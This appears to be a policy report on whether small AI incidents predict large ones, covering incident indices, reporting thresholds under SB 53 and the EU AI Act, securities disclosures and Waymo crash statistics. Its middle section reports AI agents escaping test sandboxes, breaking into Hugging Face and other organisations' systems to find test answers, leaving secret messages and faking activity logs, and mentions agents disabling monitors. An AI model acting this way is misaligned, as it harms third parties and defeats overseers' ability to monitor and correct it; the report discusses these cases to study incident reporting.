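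### Fewer AI incidents per use, but larger losses

Small and large AI harms appear to be moving in different directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of incidents involving frontier AI with an index of its use. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts. It roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while the usage index grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period.

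The fall in the ratio doesn't depend on any one data series. Whichever one is left out, the 2025 ratio is between 11 and 31 percent of its 2023 level. But there are only three annual figures, and the incident index counts misuse that companies stopped as well as actual harm. The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller fall. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message dropped by only 12.5 percent between 2024 and 2025, possibly because the company was getting better at finding violations.

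The report's evidence of "thickening tails" is a series of cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. In 2025, Google faced a lawsuit alleging that false claims by its AI search feature had cost Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, tens of millions of dollars in contracts. According to the report, wrongful death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

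These cases suggest that the largest losses are growing, but they don't show that the tail is getting heavier. More incidents produce a larger maximum even if the severity distribution stays the same. The index rose by a factor of 3.77 in two years. If the number of incidents rose by the same factor and the Pareto exponent is 1.5, the typical largest loss would be about 2.4 times as big. The jump from a refund to a multimillion-dollar contract is far greater than that, but nobody has shown that the refund was the largest AI loss of 2022. The losses could also have grown because people use AI for more valuable work, which would enlarge harms of every size and leave the exponent unchanged.

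Insurers would normally use claims data to judge whether small losses indicate how bad the large ones will be, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that there are no histories of closed claims for AI agents. They therefore simulated 25,000 agent tasks and assigned losses by fixed rules. Their pricing method, which uses customer details and a log of the agent's actions, reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. This result shows that the method can recover losses generated by the simulation's own rules, but it can't show how heavy the tail of real losses is.

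### AI harms that may share a cause

Small and large harms from chatbots' false statements may well come from the same process. A language model fabricated both Air Canada's refund policy and the alleged claims about Wolf River Electric, and their cost depended on who relied on them. Mistakes by coding agents may be similar. Xu and colleagues observe that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial system. If so, a forecaster could estimate the rate of a fault from many failures that cost little, such as the deletion of a test database, then estimate the possible losses from the value of the systems that agents can change.

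A fault that strikes many customers at once is harder to foresee from individual errors. Xu and colleagues model this with a probability q that a common failure, such as a bad model update, affects everyone. With many customers, the variance of the average loss approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a common failure − average loss otherwise)²

and adding more customers doesn't reduce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average loss is $100 per customer in an ordinary year and $10,000 in a year with a common failure, which has a 1 percent chance of occurring. The standard deviation of the average loss can't fall much below $985, however many customers the insurer has. There is also a 90 percent chance that ten years of claims would include no common failure, so even a complete record of small losses would probably give no sign of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that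 three model providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, which makes such failures a serious concern.

The assumption that small incidents show how bad large ones will be probably fails more often for deliberate misuse than for accidents. An attacker chooses a valuable target and keeps trying, whereas an accidental error harms whoever encounters it. New capabilities can also make a kind of attack possible for the first time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic's Mythos-class models, with their safeguards disabled or bypassed, found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Records of scams that used earlier models would have been little help in predicting the damage from attacks on those flaws.

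There may be no earlier losses to extrapolate from when estimating the severity of a serious loss of control. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An incident database can hold only the first kind. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism, and have been asked in an official exercise to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. However, such estimates depend on expert judgement, and there may be no losses to check them against.

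Small control incidents could still be useful as warnings, as roof falls are in mining. An agent that disables a monitor and then does nothing harmful has still defeated a safeguard that might one day be needed to prevent a disaster. One such incident is probably a better warning than many wrong answers about refunds. It is unknown whether the same tendencies would lead to a severe loss of control, because no record yet links the minor cases to severe ones.

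### Data that would distinguish one process from several

The simplest test is to compare the causes of small and large incidents. If size doesn't depend on cause, each cause should account for about the same share of incidents above the threshold as below it. American health-data breaches fail this test, since hacking accounts for about 1 percent of small breaches and 81 percent of large ones. In the invented example with two causes, the second cause accounts for 9 percent of incidents up to $10,000 and ten of the 19 above that. If the causes had been equally severe, the second would have accounted for about two of the 19, so even a short list of large incidents can reveal a big difference. The people who classify the causes should not know how much harm each incident did, because investigators tend to look harder for complicated causes when somebody has died.

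Analysts could also calculate the number of incidents per unit of use for each size of loss. If this rate fell by the same 80 percent for losses of $1,000 and $1 million, small incidents would be a reasonable guide to the trend in large ones. If it fell much less for the large losses, that would repeat the pattern in workers' compensation. The records would need to include the value of the work or systems exposed, so that analysts could tell whether losses were larger because failures were more dangerous or because more was at stake.

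Following the same AI deployments over time, as Yorio and Moore followed mines, would show whether minor failures predict severe ones after accounting for usage. A developer could get stronger evidence about causes by correcting a fault for a random half of its customers first. If both small and large losses declined among those customers, the two would probably share that cause. Such a trial would need a great many customers because severe losses are rare. Yorio and Moore had 13 years of data on more than 27,000 mines and still had only 668 mine-years with a death to study.

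## What developers disclose when only incidents above a threshold must be reported

Tests like these need reports of severe incidents. For the most advanced AI systems, the available reports depend on what the law requires developers to report and what else they choose to disclose. In 2026, AI agents from several companies acted outside their tests and interfered with real organisations, and these cases show how much the reporting laws cover.

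### Five incidents and how they came to light

The best-known incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause on 21 July, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

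Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, then did so by emailing a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). It later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google made this public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google said the model had believed the access was within the scope of the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

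Two incidents at Anthropic involved no hacking. One was the filing of the 20 incomplete visa applications mentioned earlier, none of which the State Department processed. In the other, Hoefer writes, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who criticised the company for taking about two months to detect and report it.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
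| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | June to July | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI then named its agents as the cause | Five days between the two statements |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Not established here | OpenAI emailed the Australian government | A month after discovery |
| Gemini and three companies | Around July | Google answered a newspaper's question in September | Nearly two months |
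| Anthropic model and visa applications | May and August | Anthropic told the government, and the public in October | Two to five months after the event |
| Anthropic model and the police tip | July | Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October | More than two months after the event, but about two weeks at most after detection |

Most of the published numbers measure activity rather than harm. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and KQED reports that it involved more than 17,000 automated actions. But in July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. A forecaster can't convert 17,000 actions into a dollar loss, so even this unusually well-documented incident lacks the figure needed to estimate severity.

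### Whether California's law applied

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm of a kind that nobody has reported in this case, so only the fourth, which covers a model deceiving its developer, could apply.

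Arnold and Llerena split that provision into three elements: the agents must have deceived OpenAI, the deception must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. They doubt whether the incident clearly met any of these. They think the third is the hardest to satisfy, because the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

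Sources disagree even about the second element. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. Their reading is closer to the wording of the law.

The evidence on deception also changed after Snow spoke. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, published an investigation of the incident. Mission Local reports that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception easier to argue, but the incident would still have to meet the other two elements. A company that learns such facts months later may have to decide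 again whether the incident is reportable.

Fischer and Presta concluded at the end of November that no breakout so far had clearly met the state threshold. The New York and Illinois laws that start in 2027 use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta also found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process.

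In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to frontier models during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would fit this definition, and the Gemini incident probably would too. The Medicare case might depend on whether the statistics portal held anything confidential. The visa applications and the police tip would apparently remain outside the law, because the models did not need to bypass any security controls to send them.

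Because of the word "could", developers would sometimes report events in which nobody lost anything, so this record too would have to separate actual harm from potential harm.

### The dispute in Europe

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Commission's AI Office, but lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the incident may fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the harms it lists. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

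The EU AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for more information, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, although some accounts describe the requests as one. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

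The AI Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Commission's powers reach that far. Most of the five incidents happened during testing, so a broad exemption would leave Europe's record without incidents from the setting where the most capable agents have so far caused trouble.

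Even a well-enforced reporting duty would give outside researchers little information, because companies send these reports to the authorities and not to the public.

### What an empty file can tell a forecaster

If no known incident clearly meets the state threshold, the mandatory record may hold almost nothing. An empty file does contain some information about frequency. If qualifying incidents occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of a year with none is

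P(no incidents) = e^(−λ)

This falls below 5 percent once λ exceeds about 3. A forecaster who saw no reports in a year could therefore be fairly confident that qualifying incidents occur less than about three times a year on average, if companies report every one.

An empty file is much less informative about severity. The estimator for a truncated Pareto distribution divides the number of reports by the sum of the logarithms of the reported losses, so with no reports it is zero divided by zero. The forecaster can only work out which distributions would have made an empty file unlikely.

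Suppose that the law in the running example required a report only when a loss exceeded $1 billion. (SB 53 also covers some injuries, so its real threshold is lower for certain events.) With 1,000 incidents a year and an exponent of 1.5, such a loss would occur once in a million years. With an exponent of 0.54, the very heavy tail from one reading of the MIT ratings, it would occur about once in 21 months, but 56 percent of years would still have no report. One year without a report could rule out only exponents below about 0.42, so it could not distinguish a distribution with a modest average loss from one with an infinite average.

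A few reports would be only slightly better. The standard error of the estimated exponent is about α/√m, where α is the true exponent and m is the number of reports, so with four reports and a true exponent of 1.5 it would be 0.75. At two reports a year, reducing it to 0.15 would take 50 years, and the AI systems in the early reports would be long out of use by then.

### Disclosure without a rule

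Because the mandatory record is so thin, forecasters have to rely on voluntary disclosures. But companies choose what to disclose, when and to whom, and outsiders sometimes disclose an incident first or prompt a company to do so. Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A newspaper's question prompted Google's statement. Mission Local notes that Reuters was the first to tie OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. An incident that harmed a less watchful company, or that no reporter heard about, would have been less likely to become public, whatever its size.

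A lack of disclosed incidents is therefore weak evidence that a developer is safe. When KQED covered the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED warned that others might have had them too, and named Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had disclosed none. Meta disclosed an incident within days, and Google did so in September. Ranking developers' safety by their disclosed incidents in July would have put Meta and Google ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

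Disclosure dates are also a misleading guide to how often incidents occurred. The visa applications began in May, the German website incident happened the same month, and other events followed between June and August, but almost all of the disclosures came between July and October. The attention given to the first case probably encouraged companies to search their logs and journalists to ask questions. A chart of disclosures by month would therefore show a sharp rise in late summer, even though some of the incidents were months old.

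Delayed disclosure makes recent months look safer than they were. In a hypothetical case where incidents happen at a steady rate and disclosure delays are exponentially distributed with an average of three months, about 15 percent of a month's incidents would be public by the end of that month, and about 75 percent of a year's incidents by the end of that year. Insurers correct for such delays by studying how quickly past claims arrived, but AI developers have no settled pattern of disclosure to study.

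A short legal deadline would shorten only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. California's 15-day period starts at discovery. Anthropic took more than two months to detect the false police tip and then told the police fairly soon, so the deadline would have made little difference. In the Medicare case, the month's delay came after OpenAI had discovered the breach, so a deadline could have shortened it. However, a report to California would not by itself have reached the Australian government.

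Voluntary investigations can have limits that a forecaster might overlook. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Readers can learn a good deal about one episode from the findings, but they can't calculate how often OpenAI's agents misbehaved over the summer.

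### California's first annual summary

California's Office of Emergency Services must send its first summary of critical safety incidents to the legislature and the governor by 1 January 2027. The state's register entry, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists that due date and no filed report so far.

The summary could show whether the office had any critical safety incidents to review during the law's first year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the summary showed even a few incidents, the public would learn that some incidents do reach the threshold and that somebody had reported them.

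A summary with no incidents would be much harder to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious happened, or that a company read the definition narrowly, failed to detect an incident or ignored the law. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, calls for information about incidents that the office has reviewed since its previous report, so an incident reported in December might not appear for another year. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If there were only one or two incidents, the office might find it hard to describe them in any detail without identifying the company.

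Outsiders will have little chance to find out which explanation is right. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain the underlying reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive redacted versions. Members of the public may also file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could tell the office about an incident that the developer considered too minor. But the office doesn't have to review the public's reports, as it does developers'.

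The summary also won't show how many incidents fell just short of the threshold. It doesn't have to mention the Hugging Face breach, which state officials have said did not qualify. The law doesn't require the office to publish how many reports it received and decided were below the threshold, but publishing that number would help a lot. Forecasters would at least know whether companies were erring on the side of reporting.

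### Materiality as a threshold

American securities law provides a longer record of what companies do when they must judge what is important enough to disclose. Listed companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This threshold concerns harm to the company's value, and people outside the company can suffer serious harm that doesn't affect that value.

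Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often companies' filings disclose AI incidents. They took 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between 2019 and 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed American companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share of 307 |
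|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A directly related legal consequence, but not the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| Neither | 300 | 97.7% |

General warnings were common. Filings for 278 of the incidents discussed AI risks in some way, but the warning matched both the technology and the kind of harm for only 84. An investor could read a general warning about AI mistakes without learning that the company's own system had just made one.

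The few substantive disclosures tended to involve large financial effects or formal legal proceedings. They included losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors. The average of those two losses, $391 million, would be useless as an estimate of the loss from a typical AI incident because it leaves out the other 305 incidents.

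Chincholikar and Chawla did not detect a tendency for companies to disclose more severe incidents more often. Companies substantively disclosed two of the 42 incidents in the severe group (4.8 percent) and five of the other 265 (1.9 percent). With only seven disclosures, the true difference could be large or there might be none, but companies clearly left most severe incidents unmentioned.

*Whose Risks Count?* uses a broader test and reaches a similar result. Of its 1,901 incidents, half involved a type of risk that the company mentioned neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 percent. Both studies use the AI Incident Database, so they aren't independent. Neither shows that a company broke the law by staying silent.

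Disclosure also filters harms by kind, not only by size. Companies had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. A harm spread over millions of people rarely gives any one of them a claim against the company, so it may never become a financial risk.

Company size probably affects disclosure too. Amazon had previously disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72. The paper suggests that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company that large. Suppose a loss is material when it exceeds 1 percent of annual revenue. A firm with $100 million in revenue would disclose a $2 million loss, while one with $400 billion would disclose nothing below $4 billion.

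An analyst could account for different thresholds if they were known, because the likelihood for truncated data can use a separate threshold for each company, just as it can for each year. But materiality has no fixed percentage. Each company weighs the probability and size of the effect on its investors, and companies don't state the resulting dollar threshold in their filings. Companies with no listed shares don't face the test. OpenAI appeared more often than any listed company except Alphabet in the incidents gathered for *Whose Risks Count?*, but the study had to exclude OpenAI because it made no such filings.

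### Discretion near the line

There are good reasons to keep a reporting duty narrow. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company. The office may not want a report on every agent that left its test environment, and writing one would take engineers away from containing the breach. Strauss, OReilly and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for securities filings in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, arguing that a clear definition of material AI incidents, covering events such as major outages and systematic model failures, would help companies "disclose only what matters".

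Arnold and Llerena want a wider reporting duty. To limit the burden on companies, they suggest that a company could send a brief notice while it deals with an incident and a fuller report afterwards, and that less urgent events could go into periodic reports. They also warn that if a duty arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it.

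Their main objection to the present laws is that a company must settle difficult questions before it has to file a report. It may take a long investigation to establish whether an agent deceived its developer, or whether an incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. Under the current rules, a company that looks less closely has less reason to think it must report.

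The resulting differences between companies can badly distort an estimate. Take the running example and divide the 1,000 incidents equally between two developers. The law sets a threshold of $10,000. The first developer reports every loss above it, while the second gives itself the benefit of the doubt and reports only losses that it can't plausibly put below the line, which in practice means those above $20,000. The first files about 16 reports and the second about six. A forecaster who assumed that both used $10,000 would, on average, get roughly these results:

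| | Truth | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 1.5 | 1.18 |
| Number of incidents | 1,000 | about 320 |
| Average wait for a loss above $1 million | 32 years | about 11 years |

The second developer has hidden only about ten incidents, all between $10,000 and $20,000. But leaving them out makes large losses seem more common relative to small ones, so the forecaster infers a heavier tail and many fewer incidents. It also makes the second developer look almost three times as safe as the first, although both had the same incidents.

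A forecaster who knew about this habit could discard every report below $20,000 and fit the rest. That would remove the bias and leave about 11 reports, with a standard error of about 0.45 on the exponent. The fix works because the threshold in the example is an amount of money and the second developer's private rule has a known upper limit. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is not an amount, so the forecaster could not choose a higher cutoff above which both companies were sure to have reported everything.

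Supporters of narrow rules can avoid this problem by making the rules precise. California could require a short notice whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, and a full report only if the damage exceeds a stated amount. The Hugging Face, Medicare and Gemini incidents would probably all have produced notices. A developer would still have to detect the intrusion and decide whether the agent had permission, but would not first have to predict a catastrophe.

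## What automated driving shows about counting minor crashes

Self-driving cars are already subject to a precise rule of this sort. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies named in its Standing General Order to report crashes, including many that only scratch a bumper. Some companies also publish how many miles their cars have driven. Automated driving is therefore probably the best field of AI for studying how useful a record of minor harms is when analysts know the exposure.

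### Who must report, and what

The order applies only to the manufacturers and operators it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. It covers automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver pays attention. A company must file a report if it receives notice of a qualifying crash on a public road and its system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A complaint, lawsuit or news story counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified it.

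A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies to a crash after which any vehicle needs towing. Less serious ADS crashes go into a report due by the 15th of the following month.

This lower tier previously covered any remaining ADS crash that involved personal injury or property damage, however slight (NHTSA, 2021). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, narrowed the tier by introducing a $1,000 damage threshold with two exceptions.

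| ADS crash too minor for a five-day report | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Damage above $1,000 | Report | Report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, no other vehicle involved | Report | Report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, ADS vehicle struck another vehicle or object | Report | Report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, another vehicle struck the ADS vehicle | Report | No report |

The last row can include slight injuries. If a driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and its passenger has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, the company no longer has to report the crash.

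NHTSA wanted to find defects, and its staff had found that such bumps seldom led to an investigation. The cost of reporting was another reason. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that each report takes a company two hours, at a labour cost of about $253, and that an agency analyst can review most incidents in about 15 minutes. The amendment also dropped some other paperwork, and the agency expects the total burden on companies to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

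The rule has not changed since. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA responded to fourteen public comments by keeping the order as it was and declining to add near misses or total mileage. It described the order as an early warning system that isn't currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. By the end of July, the agency was drafting a proposal to make the order a permanent regulation. Unless it adopts such a regulation or extends the order again, the reporting duty lapses in April 2028.

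### A break in the series

A forecaster who plots monthly ADS crash reports across June 2025 is combining two different records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 100 crashes a month. In 40 of them, another vehicle strikes the automated car and causes damage that averages $500 and is always under the threshold. The other 60 remain reportable and average $8,000 in damage. Another vehicle also strikes the automated car in 20 of those 60.

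| | Old rule | New rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Average damage | $5,000 | $8,000 | +60% |
| Total damage | $500,000 | $480,000 | −4% |
| Share in which another vehicle struck the automated car | 60% | 33% | −27 points |

Crashes seem to have become rarer and more costly, and the automated cars seem to be at fault more often, although nothing changed on the road. The total cost is nearly unaffected. If the fleet's mileage then grew by 5 percent a month, the count would return to 100 in under a year, and a chart would seem to show that safety had improved and then worsened again.

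Two other changes affect the count. Under earlier versions, a car's operator and the developer of its software might both report the same crash. Now one report is usually enough, so an analyst who counts reports instead of crashes would see a further drop. Companies also no longer confirm when they have nothing to report for a month, so a month with no crashes looks the same as one in which a company failed to file.

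NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) gives the first official totals under the new rule. Between June and December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged ADS crashes and 787 involving Level 2 systems. The ADS total is equivalent to about 950 crashes a year, but the agency assumed about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year in its paperwork estimate. Using that assumption as a baseline would make crashes appear to have fallen sharply.

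Analysts can avoid the break by following an outcome that was reportable throughout, such as airbag deployments in ADS crashes. They could also apply the new rule to the old reports, but they would need to know which crashes did less than $1,000 of damage, which companies had no reason to work out when every crash was reportable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crashes driverless cars and human drivers have, uses only reports from 2021 to 2024.

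### Why human drivers look safer than they are

Operators of driverless taxis have cameras and sensors on every car and a legal duty to report crashes, whereas a person who scrapes a parked car may tell nobody. NHTSA estimates that police never record about 60 percent of human drivers' crashes that only damage property and about 32 percent of those that cause non-fatal injuries. Police record nearly all fatal crashes.

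Suppose human drivers have ten property-damage crashes and two injury crashes per million miles, and an automated fleet has half as many of each and reports every one. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the two official percentages.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers, true rate | Human drivers, police records | Automated fleet | Apparent difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
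| Property damage only | 10 | 4 | 5 | 25% more | 50% fewer |
| Injury | 2 | 1.36 | 1 | 26% fewer | 50% fewer |
| All | 12 | 5.36 | 6 | 12% more | 50% fewer |

The fleet halves both kinds of crash, but a comparison with police records makes it look worse than human drivers overall. The comparison also suggests that automation prevents injuries but causes more minor crashes. That pattern arises entirely because police records miss some of human drivers' crashes, including a larger share of the minor ones.

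Dividing the police figures by 0.4 and 0.68 corrects them in this example. In practice, the correction has to use a single national percentage, even though the probability that a crash is reported varies with the size of the damage and the place. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, stopped showing police-reported crashes on its safety website because California's police data systematically omit property-damage crashes, making the state hard to compare with others (Waymo, 2025). The results can still be downloaded.

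The regulator doesn't collect mileage, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that without it, a crash count mixes how well a system drives with how widely a company has deployed it. Crash rates per mile also have to use the same unit for automated and human driving. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts only its own car, so the fair human benchmark is crashed vehicles per mile.

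Two incident rates can be close even when the data behind them don't match. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* makes a rough calculation, dividing self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by autonomous miles driven in California, and gets 1.67 per million miles. The paper cautions against comparing this with the national rate for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The database includes near misses and software faults that police would not record, and its incidents come from several places while the miles come only from California.

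### Waymo compared with human drivers

The most detailed comparisons concern Waymo's "rider-only" service, in which no human drives the car, either from inside or remotely. Waymo's researchers count the crashes in the company's reports under the federal order, divide by the company's mileage, and compare the resulting rate with police data from the same areas. Outsiders can check the crash reports but must rely on Waymo for the mileage.

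*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 7.1 million miles driven up to October 2023 in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The newest peer-reviewed study from the same research programme, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. Both appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and Kusano, Scanlon and Victor, who worked on both, are Waymo employees. Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas by June 2026, according to totals the company has since published.

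| Miles | Outcome | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Police-reported crash | 55% lower |
| 7.1 million | Crash with any reported injury | 80% lower |
| 56.7 million | Crash with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% lower |
| 271 million | Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 82% lower |
| 271 million | Crash with a serious injury or worse | 95% lower |

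The first two results come from the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, and the third from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which also reports 96 percent fewer intersection crashes and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes.

The correction for unreported human crashes matters less here than in the invented example, because the measured difference is so large that no plausible correction would make Waymo's cars look worse than human drivers on injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the 7.1-million-mile study corrected its benchmarks for under-reporting, vehicle type and road type. If the under-reporting correction was based on 32 percent of injury crashes going unreported, removing it would reduce the 80 percent difference to about 71 percent. If the true share were 45 percent, the difference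 would be about 84 percent.

The results for serious injuries depend on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark predicts. If that is a 95 percent reduction, the benchmark predicts about 58 and the cars had about three. With so few crashes, chance alone gives the reduction a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 85 to 99 percent, even if the benchmark is exactly right. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, the same arithmetic gives about 78 against an expected 435, so chance affects that estimate much less.

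The reduction seems to grow with severity, from 55 percent for police-reported crashes to 95 percent for serious injuries. Some of this growth may be the illusion in the earlier table, since a fleet reports its minor crashes more fully than human drivers do. It probably isn't all illusion, because airbag deployments are hard to overlook in either record and their reduction is also large, at 82 percent. But the range for serious injuries extends down to 85 percent, barely above the airbag figure, so chance could explain much of the difference between those two.

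If the pattern is real, a fixed ratio like Heinrich's is a poor way to forecast severe crashes from minor ones. A forecaster who applied the 55 percent reduction to serious-injury crashes would have expected about 26 of them over the 271 million miles, instead of the three that occurred. The studies cover different miles and places, so this is a rough check, but the error is large.

The data on deaths are even more limited. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million vehicle miles, so at the national average we would expect only about three deaths over Waymo's whole mileage. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results may not hold for rural highways.

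### The evidence from insurance claims

Insurance claims can capture crashes that drivers don't report to the police, because the owner of the other car usually wants somebody to pay for the damage. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, compared third-party liability claims, which other people make for damage or injury that the insured vehicle caused, for Waymo's vehicles and human drivers. They adjusted the benchmark for human drivers to the postal codes where Waymo operates.

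The first version covered 3.8 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives the results of the second, which covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin:

| Type of claim | Compared with all human drivers | Compared with drivers of the newest cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
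| Bodily injury | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

Many new cars brake automatically or warn the driver of a hazard, so the second comparison helps show how much of Waymo's advantage over the average driver comes from using modern vehicles. The advantage is only two percentage points smaller against the newer cars.

This too is a per-payment record, since it leaves out every crash for which nobody made a claim. Its strength is that roughly the same filter applies to Waymo and to human drivers. But a human driver may pay for a dent in cash to keep a claim off their record, and someone hit by a robotaxi may be quicker to claim against a large company than against a private driver. Both effects would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. On the other hand, Waymo's cameras may discourage doubtful claims, which would make the advantage look larger.

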